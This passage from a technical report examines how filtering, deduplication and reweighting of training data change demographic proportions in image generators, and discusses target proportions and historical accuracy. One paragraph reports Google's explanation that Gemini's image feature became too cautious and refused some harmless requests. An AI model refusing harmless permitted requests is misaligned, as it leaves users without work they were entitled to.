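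Hong, Agnew and colleagues point out that some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, so these differences do not prove that CLIP filtering removes images because of who is in them. They audited the data without training a model, so they did not measure the effect on generated images. If a model generating images without prompts reproduced the filtered proportions, the share of women it generated would fall by about three percentage points.

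Weights about 15% higher for women than for men would restore the original gender split and reduce the effective sample size by only about half a percent. A developer who wants to keep the other languages would do better to change the filter, for instance by using a model that supports them.

### Removing near-duplicates

Web datasets also contain many copies of the same picture. OpenAI removed almost a quarter of DALL·E 2's data as near-duplicates, mainly to stop the model from copying its training images. An earlier model had copied training images for fewer than 1% of 50,000 prompts, and every copied image had many near-duplicates in the data. After deduplication, OpenAI found no copied images in the model's output. People slightly preferred images from the model trained on the deduplicated data.

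Oversampling a minority group by showing each of its images five times brings back the repetition that deduplication removes, which can lead the model to copy those images. The risk is probably smaller for photographs, since most of the pictures that OpenAI's model copied were simple graphics, which are easier to memorise. Still, a developer who oversamples should check the minority images in particular for copying.

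Deduplication can also change the proportions of groups, because some groups' pictures may have more copies than others, or may look more alike to the software. Slyman, Lee and colleagues, in *FairDeDup* (2024), studied SemDeDup, a method that also removes different pictures with nearly the same content. It works in three steps:

1. Convert every image into CLIP features and group similar images into clusters (50,000 of them for LAION-400M).
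2. Within each cluster, find the images whose features are closer together than a chosen threshold.
3. From each set of such near-duplicates, keep the image furthest from the centre of the cluster.

FairDeDup changes only the last step. It uses CLIP to score how well each image matches the researchers' descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. As the algorithm works through a cluster, it tracks the average score for each combination among the images it has kept. From the next set of near-duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the combination with the lowest average. Because it does this separately in each cluster, it cannot make up for a lack of female doctors by keeping more female nurses.

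Slyman and colleagues trained CLIP models on the full LAION-400M and on versions that each method had cut by half. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the correct answer was among the model's top five in 89.9% of cases with the full data and 89.7% with either smaller version. They then tested how well the models recognised 52 categories of people in FACET, a set of photographs with labels for perceived gender, skin tone and age. The table shows the difference in recognition rates between two groups, averaged over the categories and for the worst category:

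| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Masculine and feminine, worst | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Lighter and darker skin, worst | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Middle-aged and younger, worst | 0.268 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
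| Middle-aged and older, average | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Middle-aged and older, worst | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.153 |

Ordinary deduplication widened the gender gaps and had mixed effects on the others. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup in all but one row. Most of the averages differ by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance, so the improvements for the worst categories are more convincing.

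The models also searched a set of faces for descriptions such as "a smart person". After training on the full data, the favoured gender in the top 1,000 results exceeded its normal share by roughly 13%. This excess rose to 17% with SemDeDup and returned to 13% with FairDeDup. For age, however, FairDeDup increased it from 27% to 34%.

These tests all measure how CLIP recognises and ranks people. For image generators, deduplication's effect on each group's share of the data matters more. Slyman and colleagues measured this by deduplicating the labelled FACET photographs. The share of people outside the majority gender fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. The share with darker skin tones fell from 51.3% to 50.5% and 51.1% respectively, and the share who were not middle-aged fell from 44.7% to 43.6% and 44.1%. SemDeDup reduced each share by about one percentage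 point, and FairDeDup avoided between two-fifths and three-quarters of that loss. The CLIP filter caused a much larger loss for women in DataComp, although the datasets are too different for an exact comparison.

### Balancing groups and their associations

FairDeDup can only choose among near-duplicates, so it cannot change the proportions much. To reach a particular target, a developer has to select or weight images for that purpose. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for WebLI, a large collection of captioned web images, and trained more than 150 CLIP models to see what changed.

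They separate the size of each group from what the group appears with. Let s_k be 1 if an image shows group k and 0 otherwise, and let y_r do the same for a concept r, such as an occupation. With π_k as the target share of group k, they define

representation bias = the largest value of | π_k − E[s_k] | over all groups

association bias = the largest value of | E[y_r | s_k = 1] − E[y_r | s_k = 0] | over all groups and concepts

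Suppose a dataset has 100 images of engineers, 80 of them men, and 100 images of nurses, 80 of them women. Men and women each appear in 100 images, so the representation bias is zero for a 50/50 target. But 80% of the men are engineers and only 20% of the women are, so the association bias is 60 percentage points. A model trained on these images could generate equal numbers of men and women overall and still show men in 80% of its images of engineers.

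Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), looks for a weight q for each image-text pair. To bring the overall group shares close to the target, the weights have to satisfy

| E[ q · (s_k − π_k) ] | ≤ ε_R

where ε_R is a small tolerance. To remove the associations, they also have to satisfy

| E[ q · (s_k − π_k) · y_r ] | ≤ ε_D

for every group and concept. Since y_r is zero for all images without concept r, this condition makes each group's weighted share among engineers match the target too. In the example, a developer who only removes images would have to drop 60 of the male engineers and 60 of the female nurses, leaving 80 of the 200 images.

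Many weights may meet these conditions, and M4 chooses the most even ones. If all pairs are equally valuable, it minimises

½ · E[ (q − η)² ] + V · (total violation of the conditions)

where η is the average weight and V sets how strictly to enforce the balance. Treating violations as a penalty allows a compromise when the conditions conflict. A developer can also mark some pairs as more valuable, which keeps their weights closer to the average. The algorithm reads one pair at a time and stores only two numbers per condition, plus one for the average weight, so it can handle web-scale data.

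Alabdulmohsin and colleagues kept each image-text pair with probability q. They could keep 90% of the data and still meet the conditions, presumably because most web images do not show a person in one of the listed occupations.

The method needs labels for both groups and concepts. The researchers took them from an image classifier and from words in the captions, and kept the two sources separate. In one example, the classifier detects a woman but the caption describes a male doctor. If they had merged the labels, they could have missed a correlation between the gender in the image and the occupation in the caption, and CLIP learns from such correlations.

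Other objects can link gender to an occupation. Cockpits look like machines, for instance, and machines may appear with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers therefore made a second balanced version that also removed the correlation between gender and 42 objects suggested by a language model, including briefcases, tools and computers.

### What balancing did to CLIP

Both versions made CLIP less likely to prefer "man" over "woman" for images that give no evidence of gender. Including the 42 objects reduced this general preference further, but it made the associations between gender and occupation worse than they were when only occupations were balanced. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the additional conditions competed with the original ones. They also warn that balancing an incomplete list of such objects can sometimes increase the dependence on gender.

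The general preference also depended heavily on the most recent training data, even when this was only the last 10% of training. The associations with occupations changed gradually the longer the model trained on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. The researchers therefore recommend using balanced data from the start. If image generators behave the same way, a short fine-tuning run on balanced data could correct the overall gender split but still leave most engineers male, though this study did not include generators.

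A larger experiment gives the clearest numbers. The researchers trained SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different loss, on 10 billion examples from which they had removed poorly matching captions. They showed the model one photograph of a man and one of a woman, and asked which person had a given occupation. The table shows the gap between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation with the largest gap:

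| Test photographs | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, this is a change from about 69/31 to 65/35. Balancing removed only 12% to 28% of the largest gap. This experiment used the version with the 42 objects, and balancing for occupations alone might have removed more. Label errors and objects missing from the list probably also contributed to the remaining gap.

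The earlier objection that importance weights lose their effect in large networks is less of a problem here. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that a model trained on billions of examples for only a few passes does not fit each one perfectly.

In the main experiments, balancing made CLIP slightly better at classifying images but worse at matching them with captions. The researchers traced this to a drop in the number of people in the data. M4 removed only 10% of all pairs, but an object detector found about 25% fewer adults afterwards. Most ImageNet pictures do not show people, whereas about 40% of the images in COCO, one of the sets used for testing captions, have captions that mention them. When the researchers removed images of people at random instead, they got the same pattern.

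Using SigLIP and the better captions avoided this loss. Balancing then raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and the success rate for finding the right COCO caption from 86.0% to 87.1%. However, removing a quarter of the images of adults would be a disadvantage for an image generator meant to generate people well. Weighting or oversampling would keep those images.

The CLIP results are still relevant to image generators, because Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder from CLIP and many developers use CLIP to filter their data. But the results do not show how much balancing would change the people in generated images.

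### Balancing by words in captions

A simpler kind of balancing needs no group labels. The creators of CLIP limited how many training pairs they collected for each of 500,000 search terms, but did not publish the data. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, reconstructed the procedure and called their version MetaCLIP:

1. Compile 500,000 terms from Wikipedia and the dictionary WordNet.
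2. Find the captions that contain each term, and count them. Discard captions without any match.
3. Give each term a selection probability of 20,000 divided by its count, or 1 if it has fewer than 20,000 matches.
4. Keep a pair if at least one of the terms in its caption selects it.

If a caption contains terms with counts n_1, n_2 and so on, the probability of keeping it is therefore

1 − (1 − p_1) · (1 − p_2) · …, with p_j = min(1, 20,000 / n_j)

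The filter always keeps a caption with at least one rare term but rarely keeps one with only very common terms. In a pool of 1.6 billion pairs, only 3.2% of the terms had more than 20,000 matches, but these accounted for 94.5% of all matches. "Photo" alone had 54 million. Limiting the common terms raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 60.8% to 65.5% with the same number of training steps.

The effect on demographic skew depends on whether the captions mention the demographic group. Suppose "engineer" appears in 800,000 captions and 80% of the people pictured are men, while "nurse" appears in 200,000 and 80% are women. Men make up 68% of the people overall. If no other terms matter, the procedure keeps about 20,000 image-caption pairs for each occupation, and the overall split becomes 50/50. But it selects male and female engineers with the same probability, so 80% of the engineers are still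 men. As in the 200-image example above, there is no representation bias, but the association bias is 60 points.

Words for groups do not solve this. "Black" was among the 20 most common terms, with 33 million matches, but when Hong, Agnew and colleagues inspected DataComp captions containing "black" and "white", the words mostly described clothing. Limiting matches for "Black" would therefore mainly reduce the number of images of black clothing. Of the 500,000 terms, 114,000 had no matches in the pool, so they cannot contribute.

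*The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes this kind of curation as one step of a more general procedure that repeatedly adjusts data towards chosen proportions. One step brings the terms closer to equal frequency without making them equal. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) criticises MetaCLIP for relying on web captions, which are often inaccurate, and ignoring what the images show. It adds a second selection step that clusters the images by appearance and samples from the clusters. This could balance visual content that captions don't mention, but the clusters may not correspond to demographic groups.

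### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's recent system cards present its safety measures as a continuation of earlier work. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) introduces image generation built into GPT-4o and refers to existing safety infrastructure and lessons from DALL·E and the video generator Sora. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes measures with the same foundations as those for version 1.5, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) builds on version 2.0.

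This continuity does not show whether OpenAI still reweights its training data, or towards which proportions. The safety system for DALL·E 3 included data filters, refusals, lists of blocked words, prompt rewriting and classifiers that check the finished images, so OpenAI could keep the same foundations and still change how it selects its data. The figures from 2022 apply to DALL·E 2 and may not describe current models.

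Outsiders also cannot easily infer the proportions in the training data from a product's images, because prompt rewriting can hide what the model learned. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* reports on a study of 4,800 farm images from DALL·E 3. With automatic rewriting, 91% of the pig farms appeared outdoors. When the researchers told the system to use their prompts unchanged, 96% of the images showed the animals indoors. Similarly, a product could generate balanced groups of people from a skewed model, and the skew would return for anyone who used that model without the rewriting.

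## What reweighting does to individual prompts, and which proportions to aim for

Prompt rewriting can change who appears for one prompt without affecting any other, but reweighting cannot if each weight depends only on the image, as it does when the weights come from the discriminators used by Choi and colleagues and by OpenAI. A model without prompts has only one distribution to correct, whereas a text-to-image model learns a separate distribution for every caption, and the same weights change them all.

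### The same factor for every caption

Write c for a caption and p_bias(x | c) for the distribution of images x that come with it. Training pairs follow p_bias(c) · p_bias(x | c), and multiplying each pair's loss by w(x) makes the network learn from a distribution proportional to

w(x) · p_bias(c) · p_bias(x | c)

For any one caption, p_bias(c) is a constant, so the model learns

p_new(x | c) = w(x) · p_bias(x | c) / Z(c)

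where Z(c) is the average weight of the images with that caption. If all images in a group have the same weight, w_A or w_B, then Z(c) cancels from the ratio of the two groups:

p_new(A | c) / p_new(B | c) = (w_A / w_B) · p_bias(A | c) / p_bias(B | c)

The weights that turn 90/10 into 50/50 are 0.556 and 5, so w_A / w_B is 1/9. Weighting therefore divides the ratio of A to B by nine for every caption:

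| Share of A before | Ratio of A to B before | Ratio after | Share of A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 999:1 | 111:1 | 99.1% |
| 99% | 99:1 | 11:1 | 91.7% |
| 90% | 9:1 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 50% | 1:1 | 1:9 | 10% |
| 20% | 1:4 | 1:36 | 2.7% |

Reweighting a dataset to 50/50 overall balances only the captions that had the same skew as the whole dataset. Suppose 80 of 100 images show engineers, all from group A, and 20 show teachers, ten from each group. After reweighting, the engineers still all come from A, and the teachers, who were balanced before, are now 90% B. The total is 50/50, so checking only the overall proportions would not reveal either skew.

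Guidance does not help. The ratios with and without the prompt both fall by a factor of nine, so the guided ratio does too.

Reweighting hardly changes the output for a prompt that names the group, provided the captions are accurate. Suppose men are group A. If 99.9% of the images captioned "a man reading" show men, reweighting lowers their share to 99.1%. If only 98% do, it lowers their share to 84%.

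These figures apply to fixed weights. In noise-dependent weighting, the correct weight depends on which clean images could have produced the noised one, which the caption helps to determine. A discriminator that isn't given the caption averages over all captions. If the indistinct noised image from the 90/10 example has a caption for which A outnumbers B by 999 to 1, the correct coefficient for the direction towards B is 0.009. The image-only score correction moves 0.4 from A to B whatever the caption, so it raises that coefficient from 0.001 to 0.401. Later steps may pull the image back towards A, but it would be safer to train the discriminator on images together with their captions, which requires a captioned reference set.

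### Weights for each caption

The alternative is to set the weights separately for each caption:

w(x, c) = q(g | c) / p(g | c)

Here g is the group in the image, p(g | c) is its current share of the images with caption c, and q(g | c) is the share the developer wants. The pictures of teachers in the example would all get a weight of 1. If a caption names a group, the developer can leave that caption's proportions unchanged by setting q equal to p. The average weight for each caption is also 1, so each caption keeps its share of the total weight. With image-only weights, the 20 pictures of teachers would have had 56% of the total.

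This formula cannot correct the skew among engineers, because the dataset has no engineers from group B to weight. Concepts with few images have a similar problem. If each image of a concept has a 10% chance of showing group B and the dataset has only 20 such images, there is a 12% chance that none shows B. If two do, those two images carry half of the concept's weight, and the model may copy them.

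Most web captions are nearly unique, so a developer has to pool them by concept, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. Suppose 70% of doctors in the data are men, and the developer reweights them to 50/50. This multiplies the ratio of men to women by 3/7 for every kind of doctor. The share of men falls only from 99% to 97.7% among Victorian doctors, but from 40% to 22% among paediatricians.

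*WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a text-to-image model whose pretraining data have a quota of images for each concept, with a record of the concepts that had too few images available to meet it. The quotas are not demographic, but a developer could set one for each pair of concept and demographic group. Many pairs would probably have too few images, since few of the words for people in LAION-400M appeared with anyone who was not White.

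Someone also has to choose a target share for every concept. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, set targets for prompts instead of training data. The user chooses a kind of target, such as equal shares or the proportions in a particular country. A language model then looks up the figures, cites its sources and states its confidence. There are no figures for a prompt like "a happy person", so the system defaults to equal shares of six skin types. Official statistics usually count race or ethnicity, but Nizam and Davis measure skin tone in the images, and the two do not correspond exactly. Caption weights have the same problem, since p and q must refer to the same categories.

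The number of categories grows quickly when attributes are combined. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, mention a case in which 27 attributes produce more than 7 billion combinations. They compare the generated images for a prompt with a reference distribution R chosen for that prompt, and report the largest gap:

max over h of | E_generated[h(x)] − E_R[h(x)] |

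Each function h describes a group or a combination of groups. Restricting h to simple descriptions, such as combinations of two or three attributes, keeps the task manageable. The measure is used to fine-tune a model as well as to evaluate it, but someone still has to choose R.

### Four possible targets

In their survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues find that some papers aim for equal shares and others for real-world proportions, mostly without defending either choice. The choice affects how large the measured skew is. In *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), Zheng, He and colleagues asked six language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. The target would be 33.0% if it matched actual US chief executives, 49.8% if it matched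 the population, and 50.0% for equal shares. Women were therefore overrepresented by 27 to 67 percentage points, depending on the model and the target.

The best argument for equal shares is that pictures affect whom people imagine in a role. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about the real proportions of groups. Equal shares also make small groups visible. If images matched the population, a group with 2% of the population would appear about once in 50 images, and most users look at only a few. Finally, developers can set equal shares without population statistics.

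Equal shares, however, depend on the choice of categories. If "Asian" is one of four racial categories, Asian people get 25% of the images. Splitting that category into East Asian and South Asian raises their share to 40%, although the population has not changed. Zheng and colleagues add that equal shares give each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one.

They defend population shares instead, for prompts that ask for an invented person in a present-day society. They argue that such a prompt refers to a society, so the people whose representation counts are its members. Nothing in the prompt favours one member over another, so each should count equally. Each group's target is therefore its share of the population, whether the prompt asks for a chief executive or a cleaner. Splitting one category into several does not change the other groups' shares.

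The main weakness of using population shares as the target is that someone has to choose the population. Many prompts do not mention a place, and the racial makeup of the United States is very different from that of the world. Small groups also stay rare. The choice between population shares and equal shares matters little for gender, where they differ by only 0.2 points in the US example, but it matters for attributes such as race and religion. Zheng and colleagues scored 51,840 generated texts on race, religion and sexual orientation, measuring distance from the target on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing population shares with equal shares changed a typical score for the same texts by about 0.3.

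Actual shares in an occupation are a sensible target when people will take an image as information. A newspaper illustrating an article about who runs large companies would mislead its readers with a balanced picture, and a simulation of today's workforce should match its actual makeup. Zheng and colleagues accept this target if the developer states such a purpose. Otherwise, they object that the present workforce partly results from barriers and discrimination, and that accurate statistics about it do not show that images should reproduce it.

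Even this target would require a large correction. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures.

Guidance also complicates any uneven target. Suppose a developer weights the data so that 33% of chief executives are women, and the model generates women and men equally often without a prompt. Under the earlier formula, a guidance scale of 4 would reduce the share of women to 6%. To get 33% at that scale, women would have to make up about 46% of chief executives in the weighted data.

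The last option is to leave the data as they are. This makes full use of every image, requires no demographic labels and preserves any accurate information in the data about particular places and periods. The developer also doesn't have to choose target proportions. The existing proportions result from what websites publish and which images the filters remove, and nobody planned them. They would be hard to defend as a target, but keeping them may be the best choice where a correction would do more harm.

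Whatever the target, a developer needs to decide how far the model's output may differ from it. Smith and colleagues point out that most studies name an ideal but set no tolerance, so any reduction in the gap can look like success. The tolerance also determines how many images to test. Estimating a share near 50% to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 images per prompt.

### Prompts about particular historical groups

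The prompt "the Founding Fathers of the United States" refers to specific people whose race and gender are known. The argument for population shares doesn't apply, because the prompt asks for those people, not for imagined members of a society. The objection that the proportions reflect discrimination doesn't apply either, because the exclusion of women and Black people is part of the group's history, and a diverse picture would hide that exclusion.

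The same reasoning applies to recent events. Jung and colleagues give the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, where a model should not be penalized for failing to generate women.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, prove that a model cannot be both accurate and even-handed on the same questions. If each question has k possible groups as answers and the model picks the correct one with frequency a, its evenness, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

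− [ (1 − a) · log( (1 − a) / (k − 1) ) + a · log a ] / log k

With two groups and 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.47. This limit is a reason to separate prompts that have a factual answer from those that do not, as Huang and colleagues do in their tests. A model can still be accurate about the Founding Fathers and balanced for "a doctor".

Deciding which prompts imply a gender or race is not always easy. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues compiled 60 prompts in *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), of which 20 leave race and gender open, 20 imply a gender and 20 imply a race. "Pope" and "samurai" are reasonable entries, but the race list also includes "olympic medal winner", which is hard to justify.

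Broad prompts about the past are harder still, because the documented makeup is often uncertain. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images with three models, using prompts for a person doing an everyday activity in a given century or decade. They compared the people in the images with GPT-4o's estimates of who would plausibly have done each activity. White people were generally overrepresented, and FLUX.1 generated too many men even for cooking, which GPT-4o expected to be mostly women's work until the twentieth century. Scenes of education in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, by contrast, included too many women.

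The estimates are a rough standard. For gender and shares by continent, they differed from the available statistics by 4.64 points on average. Those statistics go back only to the nineteenth century, and the researchers had no comparable data for race. Still, the results undermine the assumption that uncorrected data are historically accurate, since accurate images for some prompts about the past would show more women.

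### Accuracy lost to diversity prompts

The best-known failure was in Google's Gemini app, which the company stopped from generating images of people in February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported criticism that the app's images misrepresented the race of historical figures. Friedrich and colleagues' examples include racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War and female popes.

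Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation for the failure of Gemini's image generation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. This tuning did not account for prompts that should not produce a range. Over time, the model also became too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan attributed the failure to the tuning of the Gemini feature and did not mention the proportions in the training data of Imagen 2, the separate model that the feature used.

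Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the same kind of error. They assembled 756 test cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each consists of a historical event, a role in it and the groups that filled that role. They used GPT-4o to propose the events and to label the groups with the help of Wikipedia articles. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

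The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of the people in each role. They then repeated the requests with one of two additions. The first asked for people from diverse groups, and the second said that anyone could have the role irrespective of race or gender. A classifier assigned every face to one of seven racial categories. The table gives the results for race:

| Model and prompt | Most common group correct | Presence or absence of groups correct | Surplus groups per image |
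|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, no addition | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| DALL·E 3, "diverse" | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| DALL·E 3, "irrespective" | 72.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| DALL·E 3, "irrespective" with facts from Wikipedia | 81.1% | 69.5% | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion, no addition | 78.2% | 63.7% | – |
| Stable Diffusion, "diverse" | 76.1% | 58.6% | 2.0 |
| Stable Diffusion, "irrespective" | 77.4% | 60.8% | 1.9 |

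The first two columns of percentages count correct decisions over all seven categories, so correctly leaving out a group also raises a model's score. The last column is the average number of racial groups in the image minus the number that should be there. Classifier errors may account for some of this surplus, because one mislabelled face in a crowd can add a group to the count.

Both additions made the images less accurate. DALL·E 3's accuracy fell more than Stable Diffusion's, perhaps because DALL·E 3 follows instructions better. But accuracy was already poor without the additions. Giving DALL·E 3 the relevant facts raised its accuracy above the original level, even with the diversity instruction in place, which means that much of the problem was missing information about the event.

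Wan and colleagues' headline figures sound more dramatic, with accuracy falling by 11.03% on average and divergence from the true level of diversity rising by 181.66%. The second figure matches the average of four relative changes for DALL·E 3, two for gender and two for race. The divergence roughly quadrupled for gender and rose by 50% and 63% for race. The race results are more reliable, because the gender divergence started from a low level and one of the two gender results is identical to Stable Diffusion's on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

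Methods that take the prompt into account do better. Friedrich and colleagues added gender and race at random to Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, which produced groups that did not fit the prompt. When a language model first decided which attributes the prompt left open and then rewrote the prompt accordingly, the images were more diverse and more accurate.

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) edits the numerical representation of the prompt to remove information about demographic groups. For "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith", this method still generated mostly men, whereas adding words for demographic groups to the prompt produced some women. The paper presents this as sensitivity to context. It could also mean that the correction is weaker, since on ordinary occupations the method scored 0.56 for gender balance, where 1 means equal shares, while adding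 words to the prompt scored 0.73.

### What to expect from reweighted data

All of these interventions act on the prompt or the finished model. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of data-level reweighting on historical prompts. Friedrich and colleagues write that fine-tuning for fairness also adds diversity where it does not belong, but they did not test this. Jung and colleagues mention Kim and colleagues' noise-dependent weighting only to say that it was not specifically meant for text-to-image models. Research on historical photographs has not provided such a test either, and *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (2026) describes the use of data augmentation against demographic imbalance in black-and-white collections as relatively limited.

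The calculation for image-only weights gives some idea of the risk. If 99.9% of the pictures of a historical group show men, dividing the ratio of men to women by nine raises the chance of seeing a woman in a set of four images from 0.4% to 3.5%. A prompt that asks for diversity would raise it far more.

The risk is greater for small racial groups, because they need larger weights. Raising a group from 1% of the data to 20% multiplies its ratio to everyone else by almost 25. If 1% of the pictures captioned "Viking" show someone from that group, perhaps in a film or at a costume party, the model will generate such Vikings 20% of the time. Caption weights could prevent this by using the documented demographics of Vikings as the target, but only if the developer recognises the caption as historical and treats it separately.

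A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with reweighting and one without, and give both the 756 cases from Wan and colleagues. The test would also need prompts about ordinary occupations, since a correction too weak to have any effect would also leave the results for historical prompts unchanged.

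## Correction without a reference dataset

A developer who has chosen target proportions may still have no set of photographs that matches them. The methods of Choi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both start from a reference dataset, and OpenAI could use its own unfiltered data as a reference only because it wanted to undo the effect of a filter. Without a reference dataset, the developer has only the skewed dataset and can't tell from it alone that it is skewed.

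### Why the data alone are not enough

Suppose 70% of the people in a dataset are women. The dataset could be a fair sample of a 70/30 target, or it could be a skewed sample of a 50/50 target if the collector kept every photograph of a woman but only three in seven photographs of men. If the distribution of images within each group is the same in both cases, the overall distribution is also the same. No statistical test can then tell the two cases apart, and a larger dataset would only make the 70% estimate more precise.

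The same is true of any other skew. Let s(x) be the probability that the collection process keeps image x. Then

p_bias(x) = s(x) · p_data(x) / E_target[s(x)]

For almost any target that covers the same images, some choice of s(x) makes this equation true; the ratio p_bias / p_data only has to stay below some finite limit. All these targets therefore fit the data equally well.

Statisticians call this problem selection bias. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) notes that researchers see only the distribution of the selected cases, and that they can recover some quantities only with unbiased data from outside. The outside data can be very simple. The example in *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) is the share of each gender in a census. Both papers are about estimating causal effects, but the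 reasoning also applies to images. If the selection depends only on the group, then

p_data(x) = Σ_g q(g) · p_bias(x | g)

The target shares q(g) come from outside, and the skewed dataset supplies everything else.

Methods that work without a reference set replace it with some other information or assumption:

| Substitute | Outside information | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Stated proportions and group labels | Target shares, and a way to recognise the groups | Images within each group are already representative |
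| Even sampling over clusters | A choice of image features | Clusters match the groups and should be equally common |
| Worst-case training | The size of the smallest group to protect | Underrepresented groups have high losses |
| Generated reference images | Another model's idea of what people look like | That model is representative in everything the prompt leaves open |

### Stated proportions and group labels

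The most direct substitute for a reference dataset is to specify the target share of each group and label the training images by group. *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions* (2023) adapts the method of Choi and colleagues this way as a baseline. The baseline uses a classifier instead of a reference set and gives all K groups the same target share, so an image from group g gets a weight of 1 / (K · p(g)), where p(g) is the group's share of the training data.

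The paper describes its assumptions as milder because the method needs no reference set, but they are stronger in another respect. A discriminator with a reference set can in principle detect any difference between the skewed dataset and the target, including differences within a group. Weights based only on the group do not correct differences within it.

They can even make another skew worse. Suppose a dataset is 90% men, and 30% of the men but 80% of the women are under thirty. Young people then make up 35% of the dataset. Weighting women and men equally raises that share to 55%, because each young woman now counts five times as much as before. If the target share of young people is 35%, the developer has corrected gender but introduced a skew in age. Weighting by combinations of gender and age, as with gender and hair colour earlier, would prevent this, but only if the developer knows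 the target share of each combination.

### How label errors weaken the correction

Even a fairly accurate classifier can undo much of the correction when one group is rare. Take the 90/10 dataset again, and suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of the images in each group. It labels as B

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%

of the images. Only 68% of these actually show group B, since 5% of a large group is a lot of images. A developer who trusts the labels gives the images labelled B a weight of 0.5/0.14 = 3.57 and the rest a weight of 0.5/0.86 = 0.58. The true share of group B after weighting is

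0.095 × 3.57 + 0.005 × 0.58 = 34%

The model would therefore generate group B about a third of the time instead of half. The same calculation gives the following results for other cases, always with weights aimed at 50/50:

| True split | Labels wrong in each group | Share labelled as the smaller group | True share of the smaller group after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 5% | 45.5% | 49% |
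| 90/10 | 2.8% | 12.2% | 40% |
| 90/10 | 5% | 14.0% | 34% |
| 90/10 | 10% | 18.0% | 26% |
| 99/1 | 5% | 5.9% | 8% |

These error rates are realistic, since they correspond to the 97.2%, 95% and 90% accuracy that Girrbach and colleagues measured for their gender classifier on three test sets. Such errors hardly matter when the skew is mild, as in the overall gender split in LAION-400M.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which group is misclassified more often, and errors on the larger group affect the correction most. The most accurate gender classifier that Teo and colleagues used for GAN images was right for 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men. In a dataset with 90% men, weights from this classifier would raise the share of women to 43%. In a dataset with 90% women, they would raise the share of men only to 34%, because the classifier mistakes women for men more often than it mistakes men for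 women.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows the error rates, the formula of Teo and colleagues recovers the true share from the measured one. In the main example, it gives (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 10%. With the true share, the developer can calculate how many images of group B are behind each label. Let v be the share of B among the images labelled B, and u the share of B among the images labelled A. To reach a target share q, the images labelled B need a fraction

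M = (q − u) / (v − u)

of the total weight. Here v is 0.679 and u is 0.006, so M is 73%. The weights become 5.25 for images labelled B and 0.31 for the others, and the true split is then 50/50.

The result is sensitive to the error rates. If the classifier mislabels 7% of group A but the developer assumes 5%, group B ends up at 42%. For race and ethnicity, the true error rates are unclear, because Girrbach and colleagues' two annotators agreed with each other hardly more often than they agreed with the classifier.

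The corrected weights also put almost half of group A's total weight (47%) on the 5% of A's images that the classifier mistook for B. If A is men and most of those images show men with long hair, nearly half of the generated men will have long hair. The effective sample size also drops, from 36% with perfect labels to 25%. In the 99/1 dataset, no weights based on these labels can bring the smaller group above 16%, because only 16% of the images labelled as that group belong to it.

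For a dataset of moderate size, checking some labels by hand works better. The classifier labels 5,600 of 40,000 images as group B. If people check only those and move the mistakes back to group A, ordinary weights bring group B to 50.3%. The 200 group B images that the classifier missed make almost no difference.

### Even sampling over clusters

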